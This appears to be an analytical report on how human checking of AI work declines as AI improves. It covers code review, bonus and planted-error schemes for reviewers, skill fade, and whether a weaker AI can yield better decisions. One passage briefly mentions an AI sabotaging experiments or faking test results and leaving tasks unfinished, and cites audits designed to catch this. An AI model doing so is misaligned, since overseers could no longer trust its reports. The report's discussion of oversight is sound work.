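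Other details support the more favourable explanation. If developers had been patching faulty changes instead of reverting them, the rate of later fixes would have risen, but it stayed flat. Pull requests also grew larger while the share reverted did not rise, so the number of reverts per line of code must have fallen. But each engineer made twice as many pull requests, so a constant revert rate means about twice as many reverts per engineer. Customers could be worse off, because the product may break more often even if each change is no more likely to break it.

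A company could settle the matter by having experts carefully examine a random sample of merged changes, or by planting known defects and counting how many its reviewers catch. Either method would give it a detection rate, which reverts can't. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes related proposals by Chan and colleagues for companies that use AI to develop AI. One is to test whether a company's oversight would catch an AI told to sabotage experiments. Another is to record how serious each defect was and how long it went unnoticed. Time to discovery would be particularly useful here, because if a steady revert rate is hiding defects, they should turn up late.

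### Code that people approve without reading

Silent approvals are the closest measure in He's data of how much code nobody checked, but they are imperfect because a reviewer may read every line, find nothing wrong and approve without comment. If AI writes cleaner code, even good reviewers should comment on it less.

A colleague's approval is also only the second check, and company review records don't show whether the developer who asked the AI for the code read it closely before submitting it. When developers wrote their own code, at least one person had thought about each line, even if the reviewer hadn't. If a developer submits AI-written code without reading it closely and the reviewer hurries, there may be lines that nobody has thought about.

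Evidence from other projects is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared pull requests by people with those by five AI coding agents, which carry out programming tasks with little supervision. Developers merged pull requests from all five agents faster on average than those from people, which could suggest careless approval. However, pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments than those from people, which the researchers take as a sign that reviewers engaged with them more actively. They suggest that the agents' changes may merge faster because they are narrower in scope. The agents included Codex, Copilot and Claude. Companies regularly replace the models behind such products, so the results may not hold for the versions of late 2026.

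More comments don't necessarily mean more human attention. At He's company, automated reviewers wrote about half of all comments, and He and colleagues had to remove these before measuring what people did. Some comments on an agent's work may also be instructions for its next step. Even so, earlier research that He and colleagues review found that projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's, which suggests that reviewers aren't approving everything unread.

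Using data up to June 2026, Bodkin and colleagues found that as leading open-source AI projects produced more code, people wrote fewer review comments per line. They wrote far fewer still per line on code from accounts that run fleets of automated agents. This is consistent with reviewers being unable to keep up. But comments per line would also fall if AI wrote longer code to do the same job, even if reviewers spent as long as ever on each change.

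The clearest statements that people have stopped reading AI-written code come from the companies that build the models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he would "barely look at raw code anymore" (quoted by Bodkin and colleagues). Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, described having to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra to read what another had produced. He wrote that the change was recent and that "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code".

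Roon's remark is the evidence from generative AI that comes closest to the claim that better models lead to less checking. It concerns the most capable models of late 2026 and compares the same kind of people before and after the models improved. But it is one person's recollection. Bodkin and colleagues chose it to support their case for auditing whether staff understand the work they approve, and they don't present it as a measurement. The newer models presumably produce more code as well as better code, so even a perfect record of who read what would not show whether people stopped reading because they trusted the code or because there was too much of it. Roon wrote that they had "really no choice".

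Anthropic has forecast that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as its Claude models write it. Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding tool, Claude Code, has said Anthropic is on the third step of a scale of AI adoption and pushing towards the fourth. Bodkin and colleagues summarise the third step as one where development runs automatically and people intervene only for exceptions.

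Some mistakes in this work would never appear as reverts. Bodkin and colleagues point out that if a flaw in AI-written research code affects how a new model is trained, the company may not detect the flaw, or may have to retrain the model to remove it. They also warn that people who don't read an AI's output are less likely to notice when the AI has faked a test result or left a task unfinished.

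The companies publish some figures on human involvement. OpenAI reports how often people had to intervene in tasks of different lengths, which Bodkin and colleagues consider the closest available stand-in for understanding. But a developer can intervene because a program crashed, without having read any of its code. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. The company defines "leads" as completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects the AI's course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues note that a person can do all of this without understanding what she approves.

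## Paying people to keep checking

If people stop checking the AI's work because they rarely gain from it, a firm could pay them more to check. But an ordinary bonus for accuracy has to grow very fast as the AI improves.

Suppose a firm pays a bonus *B* for each correct result. The AI is right with probability *A*. A worker who makes effort *e* catches an error with probability *q*(*e*), and the effort costs her *c*(*e*) in time and tedium. If she never overturns correct advice, her expected payoff is

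*B* × [*A* + (1 − *A*) × *q*(*e*)] − *c*(*e*).

She adds effort until a little more would cost her as much as it earns:

*B* × (1 − *A*) × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*).

Here *q*′(*e*) is the extra chance of catching an error from a little more effort, and *c*′(*e*) is the extra burden on the worker. To hold effort steady, the firm must raise the bonus *B* in proportion to 1/(1 − *A*), which means doubling it each time the AI's error rate, 1 − *A*, halves.

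If a check costs the worker $1 and catches every error, it raises her chance of earning the bonus by 1 − *A*. She therefore checks only if *B* × (1 − *A*) is at least $1.

| AI alone | Bonus needed per correct result | Average earnings if she never checks |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | $4.00 | $3.00 |
| 85% | $6.67 | $5.67 |
| 99% | $100.00 | $99.00 |

With the 99% AI, the firm pays $100 per case for $1 worth of checking. The other $99 pays the worker for results the AI would have got right without her.

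The bonus in Dell'Acqua's experiment was about 63 cents per right decision. At that rate, a ten-second check that caught every error would have earned a recruiter an average of about 16 cents with the 75% accurate algorithm but only 9 cents with the 85% accurate one, and ten seconds of her time was worth about 11 cents. Real checks were much less reliable than that, but the same bonus can be large enough to make checking worthwhile with one algorithm and too small with a slightly better one. With a 99% accurate algorithm, the bonus would have had to be about $11 per right decision to make the same check worth her time.

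### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the "human-AI contracting paradox" in a 2025 paper. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains to managers that even when a firm would get its best results from people and AI together, it may instead delay adopting the AI, let the AI work alone and accept some failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

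Suppose each error costs a firm $1,000. With the 99% AI, the firm can pay $100 per case for checking, or skip it and lose an average of $10 per case to errors. With the 75% AI, it pays $4 per case and no errors get through. The firm is better off with the 75% AI, even though a $1 check of the 99% AI would prevent an average loss of $10.

Colliard and Zhao described a similar mechanism in 2025. With better AI, a worker who shirks is more likely to succeed anyway, so a firm has to pay her more to make effort worthwhile.

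The problem shrinks if people know where the AI is likely to fail. Suppose the 99%-accurate AI makes all its errors in a recognisable 4% of cases, where it is wrong a quarter of the time. The firm can offer a $4 bonus on each of those cases and leave the rest unchecked. That costs $16 per 100 cases, compared with $10,000 if the errors could be anywhere. Wharton therefore advises firms to value AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others.

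Wharton also suggests that the paradox helps explain why many AI projects stall after early success. It offers no data for this, and projects can stall for many other reasons.

### Can a cleverer bonus avoid the problem?

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version of the result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. They first consider pay that rises by a fixed amount for each correct result, which covers both the bonus above and random spot checks. Spot checks don't help, because a firm that inspects only one case in ten must make the bonus on an inspected case ten times as large, which comes to $1,000 with the 99% AI.

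They then allow any payment rule based only on which results were right, including prizes for overall accuracy. They prove that if workers value each extra dollar equally, the expected payment must still grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/(1 − *A*). This is a much weaker requirement, since cutting the AI's error rate from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the fixed bonus by 100 but only doubles the logarithm.

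The proof also requires a single payment rule to work at every level of AI accuracy. A firm that knows its AI's accuracy can choose a rule to suit it. For example, it could pay $158 only if 100 results in a row are right. A worker with the 99% AI who checks every case earns $158 for $100 worth of effort, a gain of $58. If she checks nothing, she has a 37% chance of the $158, which is also worth about $58. Checking only some of the cases is worth less. Under this rule, the firm pays $1.58 per case instead of $100.

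This has its own drawbacks. The firm must know whether all 100 results are right, and the worker loses the whole prize over one honest mistake. The batch also has to get larger as the AI improves, or the prize will again grow without limit.

Another option is to pay the worker for each AI error she corrects. With the 99% accurate AI, a $100 reward makes the $1 check worthwhile. The firm pays the reward on only one case in a hundred, for an average of $1 per case. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the reward depends on whether the AI was wrong as well as on the final result. The firm needs to verify only the cases that the worker changed. In the example where errors cost $1,000, checking either AI would cost $1 per case, so the firm would have no reason to prefer the weaker one.

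The worker's income would be erratic, though. About 13% of the time, she would go through 200 cases without finding an error, however careful she was.

### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose a way to make rewards more regular. The firm deliberately shows workers some wrong AI answers, which the paper calls sentinel tasks:

1. For each case, the firm decides at random, with probability *ρ*, whether to plant an error.
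2. If it does, it shows the worker a wrong AI answer to a question whose right answer it already knows. Otherwise, it shows the AI's usual answer.
3. The worker decides how carefully to check without knowing which kind of case she has.
4. If she corrects a planted error, she earns a bonus *b*.

Her effort now satisfies

*ρ* × *b* × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*).

The required bonus no longer depends on the AI's accuracy, so the firm doesn't have to raise it as the AI improves. If the firm plants errors in 10% of cases, a $10 bonus is enough to make the $1 check worthwhile. Bonuses then cost an average of $1 per case, or $1.11 per real case, since a tenth of the cases are planted.

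The scheme makes the AI less accurate from the worker's point of view. If the AI is 99% accurate and the firm plants errors in 10% of cases, she sees a wrong answer about 11% of the time. But the AI is as accurate as before on the real cases. The firm gets the alertness that a worse AI might produce without having to use one, and it can also measure the share of planted errors she catches.

The scheme fails if workers can recognise planted errors before they check, because they would then leave all the other answers unchecked. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's answers in plausible ways or reusing genuine mistakes that people have corrected. Reused mistakes should be harder to recognise, but a firm with a very accurate AI will have few of them. Workers don't have to be completely fooled, since they will still make some effort on any case they think might contain a planted error.

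The paper's experiments use simulated workers. In one, a firm wants to estimate what share of Americans approved of the presidential candidates' messages after the 2020 election. An AI predicts each respondent's answer, and the firm pays workers to check some of the predictions. Combining planted errors with a method for choosing which predictions to check cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% compared with the alternatives. In a similar test on protein data, the saving was about 70%.

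The simulated workers put in the effort that the equation predicted. Yin and colleagues also simulated workers who responded only 25% to 75% as strongly as the firm expected, and the scheme still did better than the alternatives. These tests show that the scheme could save money if people respond to it roughly as the theory predicts, but they can't show whether people do.

The model also assumes that people never replace a right answer with a wrong one, but Dell'Acqua's recruiters often did. Workers who often see planted errors and are paid for finding them might become too suspicious of good advice. A firm could discourage this by also penalising wrong corrections, but it would have to check enough ordinary cases to find those corrections.

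### When less checking is the right result

As the AI improves, checking also becomes less valuable to the firm. If an undetected error costs the firm *L*, a check that catches every error is worth *L* × (1 − *A*). With the 99% AI, a check that costs $1 is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $100. If an error costs $20, the check saves an average of 20 cents, so the firm is better off without it.

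But a firm that rewards accuracy with a fixed bonus will stop paying for checks long before they stop being worthwhile. The bonus costs the firm 1/(1 − *A*) dollars per case, so the firm gains only if *L* × (1 − *A*) is larger than that.

| AI alone | A $1 check is worthwhile if an error costs over | The firm will pay the bonus if an error costs over |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | $4 | $16 |
| 85% | $6.67 | $44 |
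| 99% | $100 | $10,000 |

The contract fails when the cost of an error falls between the values in the last two columns. With the 99% AI, a $1,000 error is well worth preventing, but the firm won't pay the bonus needed. This range widens as the AI improves. A firm could close most of it by rewarding people for making corrections or catching planted errors.

These figures include only the firm's own losses. If a missed tumour harms the patient more than it harms the hospital, less checking may benefit the hospital without being efficient overall.

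A worker's view of what is worth checking can also differ from her employer's. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, model workers who weigh the private cost of verifying an AI's output, while the institution judges them by results. They find that tiny differences in workers' ability to verify can lead to very different behaviour. In the example with the 99% AI, if the bonus is $110, a worker whose $1 check catches 92% of errors raises her expected bonus by $1.01 each time she checks, so she checks everything and misses 8% of the errors. A worker whose check catches 90% would raise hers by only 99 cents, so she checks nothing and misses them all.

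Firms can also influence effort by changing how much workers pay to use the AI. In Qi and Wang's model, the firm prefers fewer projects, each carefully reviewed, and charging workers for each use of the AI moves them closer to that. Passing on the AI's full cost can raise the firm's profit if the AI is cheap to run, but if it is expensive, the firm should cover more of the cost itself, or workers may stop using it.

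### Effort when the AI may not help

So far, the worker has known how often the AI fails and has been able to look at its answer while checking. In the model by Aouad and colleagues, she may have to decide how hard to work before she knows whether the AI has helped.

A worker's input to a task is the sum of her own effort and a contribution that depends on her skill and the AI. More input produces more output, with diminishing returns. If the AI always works, making it more capable never lowers output.

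An unreliable AI contributes *a* with probability *r* and nothing otherwise. A worker who knows *r* relies partly on help that may not arrive. Suppose, for example, that an input of *x* produces a share 1 − (1 − *x*)² of the full output, that input above 1 adds nothing, and that each unit of effort costs her 0.8. If we ignore skill, her best effort is 0.6 − *r* × *a*, or zero if that is negative.

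| AI's help when it works | How often it works | Her effort | Output when it works | Output when it fails | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.6 | – | – | 84% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.4 | 96% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 0.2 | 100% | 36% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 0 | 96% | 0% | 86% |

When the AI works half the time, making it more capable lowers average output from 80% to 68%. The worker aims for the same average input, but the actual input now varies more. Because of diminishing returns, she gains less when the AI works than she loses when it fails. Making the same AI more reliable raises output to 86%, even though she then does nothing.

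Average output with the more capable but unreliable AI is 68%. It would be 90% if she could see whether the AI had helped before choosing her effort, because she would then know when she was needed.

Aouad and colleagues prove that a more capable AI can lower output if the returns to extra work diminish at an increasing rate, as they do in this example. With other patterns of diminishing returns, a more capable AI can leave output unchanged or increase it.

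Doubling the worker's reward for output would raise average output with the more capable AI from 68% to 92%. This works because the AI fails half the time, so her effort often matters. If an AI finishes the whole task whenever it works, her effort matters only when the AI fails, and the reward needed to sustain her effort again grows with 1/(1 − *r*).

In Aouad and colleagues' model, effort also serves as practice. Workers who try harder are more likely to move up a skill level, while skills fade at a constant rate. If skills fade quickly enough, a more capable AI can lower long-run output even if it never fails. This complicates the argument that a firm should let people stop checking once errors become cheap or rare. A check worth 20 cents today may also keep someone able to catch an expensive error next year, and *L* × (1 − *A*) doesn't include that benefit.

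As evidence on skills, they cite a randomised trial in which software developers learned a new programming library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on later tests and were not detectably more productive. Developers who asked the AI conceptual questions or adapted its suggestions by hand kept learning. The trial supports the assumption that people learn less when they make less effort, but it doesn't test the model's predictions about long-run output.

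### What researchers have tested on people

The results on bonuses, planted errors and unreliable AI are mathematical and hold only for people who respond to incentives as the models assume. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea on 180 people. For each of 30 distorted images, participants chose whether to accept an AI's classification or classify the image themselves. The researchers included ten images on which people usually did better than the AI, ten on which the AI did better, and ten on which they were about equal.

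One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. Another earned 3 pence for a right answer and 3 more if they had worked it out themselves. A third group earned 3 pence for a right answer and 6 more if they had worked it out themselves, but only on images where the AI was not confident. Everyone could earn at most £1.80.

The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved joint accuracy. When Holstein and colleagues offered the bonus on every image, participants pursued the money at the expense of accuracy, because working alone could pay more even when the AI was more likely to be right. For example, if the AI is 90% likely to be right about an image and a participant is 50% likely, accepting the AI's answer earns an average of 2.7 pence, while working alone earns 3 pence.

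This is good evidence that people respond to payment for independent work, and that a poorly targeted bonus can backfire. But the researchers rewarded people for working alone rather than for checking an AI's answer. They also chose the images so that the AI's weaknesses would be common, whereas the contracting paradox is about rare errors.

Rewarding accuracy improved people's answers in the study of willingness to say "I don't know", but not in the emissions review by Beck and colleagues, where the bonus was small.

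None of these experiments measured how large a bonus has to be to keep people checking as errors become rarer. A researcher could measure this by giving people AIs that are right 75%, 85% and 99% of the time and offering several sizes of bonus with each. If the simple model is right, the bonus needed to keep people equally careful should be 25 times as large at 99% as at 75%. The 99% group would see only one natural error in every 100 cases, so measuring their detection rate would take many cases or planted errors. Planted errors would make the AI appear to be wrong more often.

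## When a less accurate AI would give better decisions

A firm that can't afford the bonuses needed to keep people checking could buy a weaker AI instead. Whether that improves decisions depends on how much less people check the better AI. None of the studies reports the break-even point, so the figures below are this report's own calculations.

### The break-even point

Let *A* be the AI's stand-alone accuracy, *e* the share of cases a person checks, and *d* the share of the AI's errors she catches in the cases she checks. If she picks cases at random and never overrides correct advice, then

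joint accuracy = *A* + (1 − *A*) × *e* × *d*.

With a 75% AI and every case checked, this is 0.75 + 0.25 × *d*. With an 85% AI, it is 0.85 + 0.15 × *e* × *d*. The better AI therefore produces worse decisions only if

*e* < 5/3 − 2/(3 × *d*).

| Errors caught when she checks | Joint accuracy with the 75% AI, all cases checked | The 85% AI does worse if she checks fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 85% | Never does worse |
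| 50% | 87.5% | 33% of cases |
| 60% | 90% | 56% of cases |
| 80% | 95% | 83% of cases |

The 40% threshold is the share of errors that the better AI eliminates, since it makes 15 errors in every 100 cases instead of 25. A weaker AI leads to better decisions only if people catch a larger share of its errors than the better AI would have avoided. Raising accuracy from 75% to 77% eliminates only 8% of errors, while raising it to 95% eliminates 80%.

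Wrong overrides make the weaker AI harder to justify. If *s* is the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly overrides when she checks, then

joint accuracy = *A* + *e* × [(1 − *A*) × *d* − *A* × *s*].

Suppose she catches 60% of errors but overrides 5% of correct advice. If she checks everything from the 75% AI, 86.25% of her decisions are now correct. The better AI leads to fewer correct decisions only if she checks less than 26% of its cases, compared with 56% before. If she overrides 7% of correct advice, the better AI leads to more correct decisions however little she checks.

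The 75% AI gives three correct recommendations for every wrong one, so each extra percentage point of correct recommendations she overrides raises the detection rate she needs by three points. If she overrode 20% of the correct recommendations, she would do no better than someone who accepted everything from the 85% AI, even if she caught every error.

A manager can test this without measuring *d* or *s*. If people using the weaker AI are right less often than the better AI alone, the firm would do better to accept all of the better AI's advice. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were right 75.4% of the time with the weaker algorithm, well short of the better algorithm's 85%.

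### What the case for a weaker AI needs

The weaker AI is the better choice only if all of these hold:

- People catch most of the errors they check for and rarely override correct advice, which usually requires private information.
- They check much less when the AI improves.
- A person has to make the final decision in every case.
- The two AIs are close in accuracy.

The second and fourth conditions pull against each other, because people are unlikely to relax much over a difference they would barely notice.

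Still, all four could hold in a hospital. Suppose a radiologist must sign every report and knows things about her patients that aren't recorded in any software. When she reads a scan closely, she catches 70% of the AI's errors and never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, she reads every scan closely, and 97% of reports are right. With an AI that is right 92% of the time, she reads only half of them closely, and just under 95% of reports are right. If the hospital had no other way to keep her reading closely, it would be right to choose the less accurate AI.

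People's private information can also affect the choice when effort doesn't change at all. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model people who treat the AI's advice as independent of what they know, even when both draw on the same evidence. A doctor who has read a blood test may count it twice if the AI has read it too. The harm depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has:

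- If the overlap is small, even people who make this mistake benefit from the AI's advice.
- If the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and it is best to withhold it until it improves.
- If the overlap is large, assistance is never the best arrangement, and the decision should pass straight from people to the AI once the AI is good enough.

In this model, withholding the AI improves decisions when the AI is weak, because a weak AI adds too little new information to make up for the double counting. Decisions would also improve if the weak AI were replaced with a better one.

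### Skills that fade when failures are rare

The case for a less accurate AI looks stronger when decisions are judged over several years. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less practised its operators are when they have to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that this applies to AI agents, and that newcomers who rely on them may never develop the skills needed to take over.

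Some evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths called adenomas. In an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), doctors working without AI found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before they were exposed to AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. All had performed more than 2,000 procedures. Other researchers have disputed whether the AI caused the drop, and Budzyń and colleagues have since issued a correction.

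Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, uses a simple model to work out how much practice people need. He calls its main result the reliability paradox and credits it to Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, who study how firms should trade today's output against tomorrow's skills. Let *h* be the share of cases that people work through themselves and *π* the AI's failure rate. The model treats AI failures as the only occasions for learning, so skill grows at the rate *φ* × *π* × *h*, where *φ* measures how fast people learn. It fades at the rate *γ* × (1 − *h*), where *γ* measures how fast they forget. Skill holds steady when these are equal, which requires

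*h* = *γ* / (*φ* × *π* + *γ*).

As *π* falls, *h* rises towards 100%, because people have fewer chances to learn from a more reliable AI and must work through more cases to keep their skills. Bauer puts the required share at 75% for software developers, whose AI he assumes fails 30% of the time, and 92% for radiologists, whose AI he assumes fails 10% of the time. He chose the learning and forgetting rates to be plausible and did not estimate them from data.

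Even if the model is right, it gives little reason to buy a worse AI. With Bauer's values for radiology, tripling the AI's failure rate from 10% to 30% would lower the share of scans that radiologists must work through only from 92% to 79%. Bauer concludes that firms must create the practice that reliable AI no longer provides.

The assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures is also doubtful. A radiologist who reads a scan by herself gets practice whether or not the AI would have read it correctly. Bauer considers a version in which people learn half as much from checking a correct AI answer as from diagnosing a failure. The required share for radiologists then drops to 67%, and the AI's accuracy hardly affects it. An AI that failed only 1% of the time would raise the share to just 69%.

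Bauer thinks people learn much less than that from checking correct answers. He cites a study in which inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly, but only 19.8% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. This shows that wrong advice misled them, but not how much they would learn from checking correct advice. Bauer calls that amount the most valuable number in the model to measure.

Other models produce very different results. In *The enrichment paradox* (2026), occasional AI failures also strengthen people's abilities, but doing just 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of those abilities. Nobody yet knows which figure is more accurate.

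Firms can also adjust how much people use an AI rather than how accurate it is. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a manager who makes this choice over time, weighing immediate productivity against the loss of skill. A firm can give people practice directly by setting aside some cases for them to do alone. This need not reduce accuracy much, because the firm can compare their answers with the AI's before acting on them.

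### When a whole community stops learning

A firm can maintain its employees' skills, but it has less reason to maintain knowledge that everyone shares. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) argues that AI could erode this shared knowledge even if each user is better off.

In their model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms. In the simplest version, a person's payoff is

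*G*(*X*) × *G*(*Y*) − cost of effort.

*X* is the precision of the community's general knowledge, *Y* is the precision of her specific knowledge, and *G* converts precision into the chance of being close enough to the truth. Her effort and the AI's advice both raise *Y*. Her effort also adds slightly to *X* for later generations, but she ignores this because her contribution is tiny.

As the AI gets better, her effort adds less to *Y*, so she learns less. Everyone else learns less too, and the community's general knowledge shrinks as the world changes and old knowledge goes out of date. Specific advice is useless without general knowledge, so a large enough loss of general knowledge can outweigh the gain from better advice. Under a mild technical condition, long-run welfare is therefore highest at some finite level of AI accuracy and falls beyond it.

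Knowledge can collapse completely if effort is very elastic, meaning that people cut it sharply when the return on it falls. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which halving the return cuts effort by about 94%. Above this threshold, a sufficiently accurate AI leads everyone to stop learning, and general knowledge disappears. Below it, a more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but the community can recover from any starting level of knowledge above zero.

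An elasticity above 4 seems high. Agarwal's fact-checkers had almost nothing to gain by checking statements that the AI rated as certain to be true, but they still spent about 60% as long on them as on statements it rated 50% likely to be true. That comparison is rough, since reading a statement takes some time and a short online task differs greatly from learning a profession. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured the elasticity it depends on.

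The same critique notes that public knowledge sharing fell by 25% on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The drop supports the idea that people contribute less when AI can help them privately. It doesn't show that programmers know less, or that a less accurate AI would leave them better off.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a temporary moratorium on AI recommendations to rebuild general knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, says in its summary that a two-phase policy is generally "necessary". But in the paper, the moratorium is unnecessary if the community starts with enough general knowledge, and the cap is unnecessary if the AI is still below the best level of accuracy.

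The paper also compares only policies that add noise to the AI's advice, so it doesn't show that a cap is better than other remedies. In the model, helping people share what they learn always raises welfare, without making the AI less accurate. If AI can discover general knowledge by itself, as it can in fields where computers can check the results, knowledge never falls to zero.

Acemoglu and colleagues make the most ambitious argument for limiting accuracy, in an analysis they call "purely theoretical". But their argument gives no single employer a reason to buy a worse AI, because the employer would bear the whole loss in accuracy, while any gain in general knowledge would be spread across the community.

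### Letting the AI decide the easy cases

A firm that doesn't need a person to make every decision can keep the more accurate AI and automate only some decisions. In Agarwal's fact-checking experiment, this selective automation worked better than having people judge every statement.

It addresses the problem of effort more directly than a weaker AI does, because people see only the cases where checking is most likely to help. But they may see too few cases to stay skilled. The best policy with GPT-5.6 Sol would leave them only about 14% of statements, which is less practice than even *The enrichment paradox* recommends. The AI's confidence must also be low when it is likely to be wrong, since people never see the errors it makes with high confidence.

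### Telling people less

If the law or public opinion requires a person to decide, the firm can keep the accurate AI but simplify what it shows. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested this on 149 loan specialists in the United States with an average of 12 years' experience. Each decided whether to approve real loan applications and earned 10 cents for every right decision. An AI trained on 300,000 past applicants estimated each applicant's chance of repaying on time.

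Every specialist judged ten applications in each of five conditions, in random order.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The AI's exact score, from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

The yes-or-no signal at 50 beat the exact score by 4 percentage points, or by about 3 after adjustment for differences between applications. Dreyfuss and Hoong had predicted this result. They argue that specialists give their own impressions too much weight. A specialist who dislikes an application might reject it if she sees a score of 55. If she learns only that the score is above 50, it could be as high as 90, so she is more likely to approve the application. Approval is the better decision because a score of 55 means a 55% chance of repayment.

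This is good evidence that showing people less information can help, but not that a less accurate AI would help. Anyone who followed either the signal at 50 or the exact score would have been right 82% of the time, so the two are equally accurate. The other two signals did no better than the exact score.

The benefit also didn't come from extra effort, since specialists spent 42.6 seconds on each application with the signal at 50, about 7% less than with the exact score. The AI had all the information they had, so their judgement could add nothing. A lender free to automate would have gained another 8 points.

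Lenders often aren't free to do that. Dreyfuss and Hoong explain that American lenders keep people in charge of larger loans partly because the lenders may have to defend their decisions against discrimination claims, which is difficult if nobody can explain how the AI reached them.

Simpler signals don't always help. Agarwal's fact-checkers did about as well with three broad ratings as with exact probabilities, perhaps because they could look things up and so had more to add to the AI's advice. *Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) shows mathematically that simplification can sometimes correct people's biases without loss, but that biases are hardest to correct in the decisions where information is most valuable.

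Simpler advice might also be used to control effort. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models review as having a fixed cost, so people either review a case or don't. The best advice then indicates whether a case deserves review and leaves out distinctions that wouldn't change that decision. This is closer to Dell'Acqua's concern than the loan experiment is, but it is a theoretical result.

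### Alerts without an answer

An AI can also point out important decisions without recommending a choice. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this on about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games, the AI showed the best move at critical moments. In others, it flagged such moments without suggesting a move. Players also played some games without help.

Showing players the best move improved their play on that turn the most, but they then made more mistakes on the moves that followed, even though they spent longer on them. Alerts improved the flagged move less, but players also did better on later moves. Both kinds of help were better than none.

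The players did worse after following excellent advice because they hadn't worked out the position for themselves. A more accurate AI therefore wouldn't have solved the problem, and a less accurate one probably wouldn't have either. Chess is an extreme case because each move depends on the plan behind the last one, whereas a recruiter who accepts advice on one applicant can start afresh with the next.

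Alerts to critical moments gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move, but weaker players gained less from them. That fits the condition about private information, since an alert helps only someone who can find the answer. Alerts also depend on the AI being accurate, because an AI that can't tell which moments are critical will flag the wrong ones.

### Planted test cases

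Weapons are rare in luggage, so airport security software inserts images of them into X-rays of real bags. This regularly gives screeners something to find and lets supervisors see who finds it. The scheme by Yin and colleagues does the same with wrong AI recommendations.

Planted errors also make it practical to measure the detection rate. If people catch about 60% of an AI's errors, a hospital needs around 200 errors to estimate that rate to within about 7 percentage points. With an AI that is 99% accurate, it would have to wait for about 20,000 ordinary cases and find out which of them the AI got wrong. It could instead plant errors in 200 test cases.

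The Tuck School of Business gives managers similar advice in its summary of research on how expertise fades. It suggests evaluating the AI's output and also testing whether staff can still spot errors.

Planted errors also give people practice, as a worse AI would. Missing one doesn't lead to a wrong decision as long as the employer uses old cases or removes the error before anyone acts on it. But the tests can mislead, because people who learn to spot crude fakes could score well and still miss the mistakes that matter.

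### Understating the AI's accuracy

It would be easier to keep the more accurate AI and tell people that it is less accurate than it is. Dell'Acqua's theorem on underrated AI implies that this could improve decisions, but only if people always find the right answer when they check.

If people can make mistakes when checking an AI's advice, even a modest lie about its accuracy can make them reject advice they should follow. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and the AI 85%, and she has no other sign of who is right when they disagree. If the hospital tells her that the AI is right 75% of the time, she will follow her own judgement and be right 80% of the time instead of 85%.

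She may also find out. If she learns the results of 100 cases, she will probably see that the AI got about 85 right. A 75% accurate AI would do that well only about 1% of the time. She would then have good reason to doubt the hospital's other claims about its software, including any warnings about where it fails. Dreyfuss and Hoong rule out deception partly because earlier research found that manipulation erodes trust and makes people less willing to use AI.

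The deception is worse if the doctor is legally responsible for the decision, because the hospital is then misleading her about evidence she will have to answer for. An employer can encourage caution honestly by stating the AI's true accuracy and describing the kinds of cases it gets wrong. Collins's comparison of the recruiters' instructions suggests that describing the AI without enthusiasm can also help.

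### Who pays for the weaker AI

Suppose staff never override correct advice, and catch 80% of the AI's errors in the cases they check. They check every case when the AI is 75% accurate, but only 30% of cases when it is 85% accurate. Out of every 100 patients, 95 get the right diagnosis with the less accurate AI and about 89 with the more accurate one. If those are the only options, the less accurate AI is better for patients on average, and a hospital could defend choosing it as it would any other choice between treatments.

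But if staff checked everything from the better AI, 97 patients would get the right diagnosis. Two patients in every 100 are therefore misdiagnosed because the hospital didn't find a way to keep its staff checking. The hospital avoids paying for bonuses, planted tests or closer supervision, but those patients are harmed. They probably won't know, because, as Bauer points out, clients can't tell from finished work whether the professional behind it could still catch the AI's mistakes.

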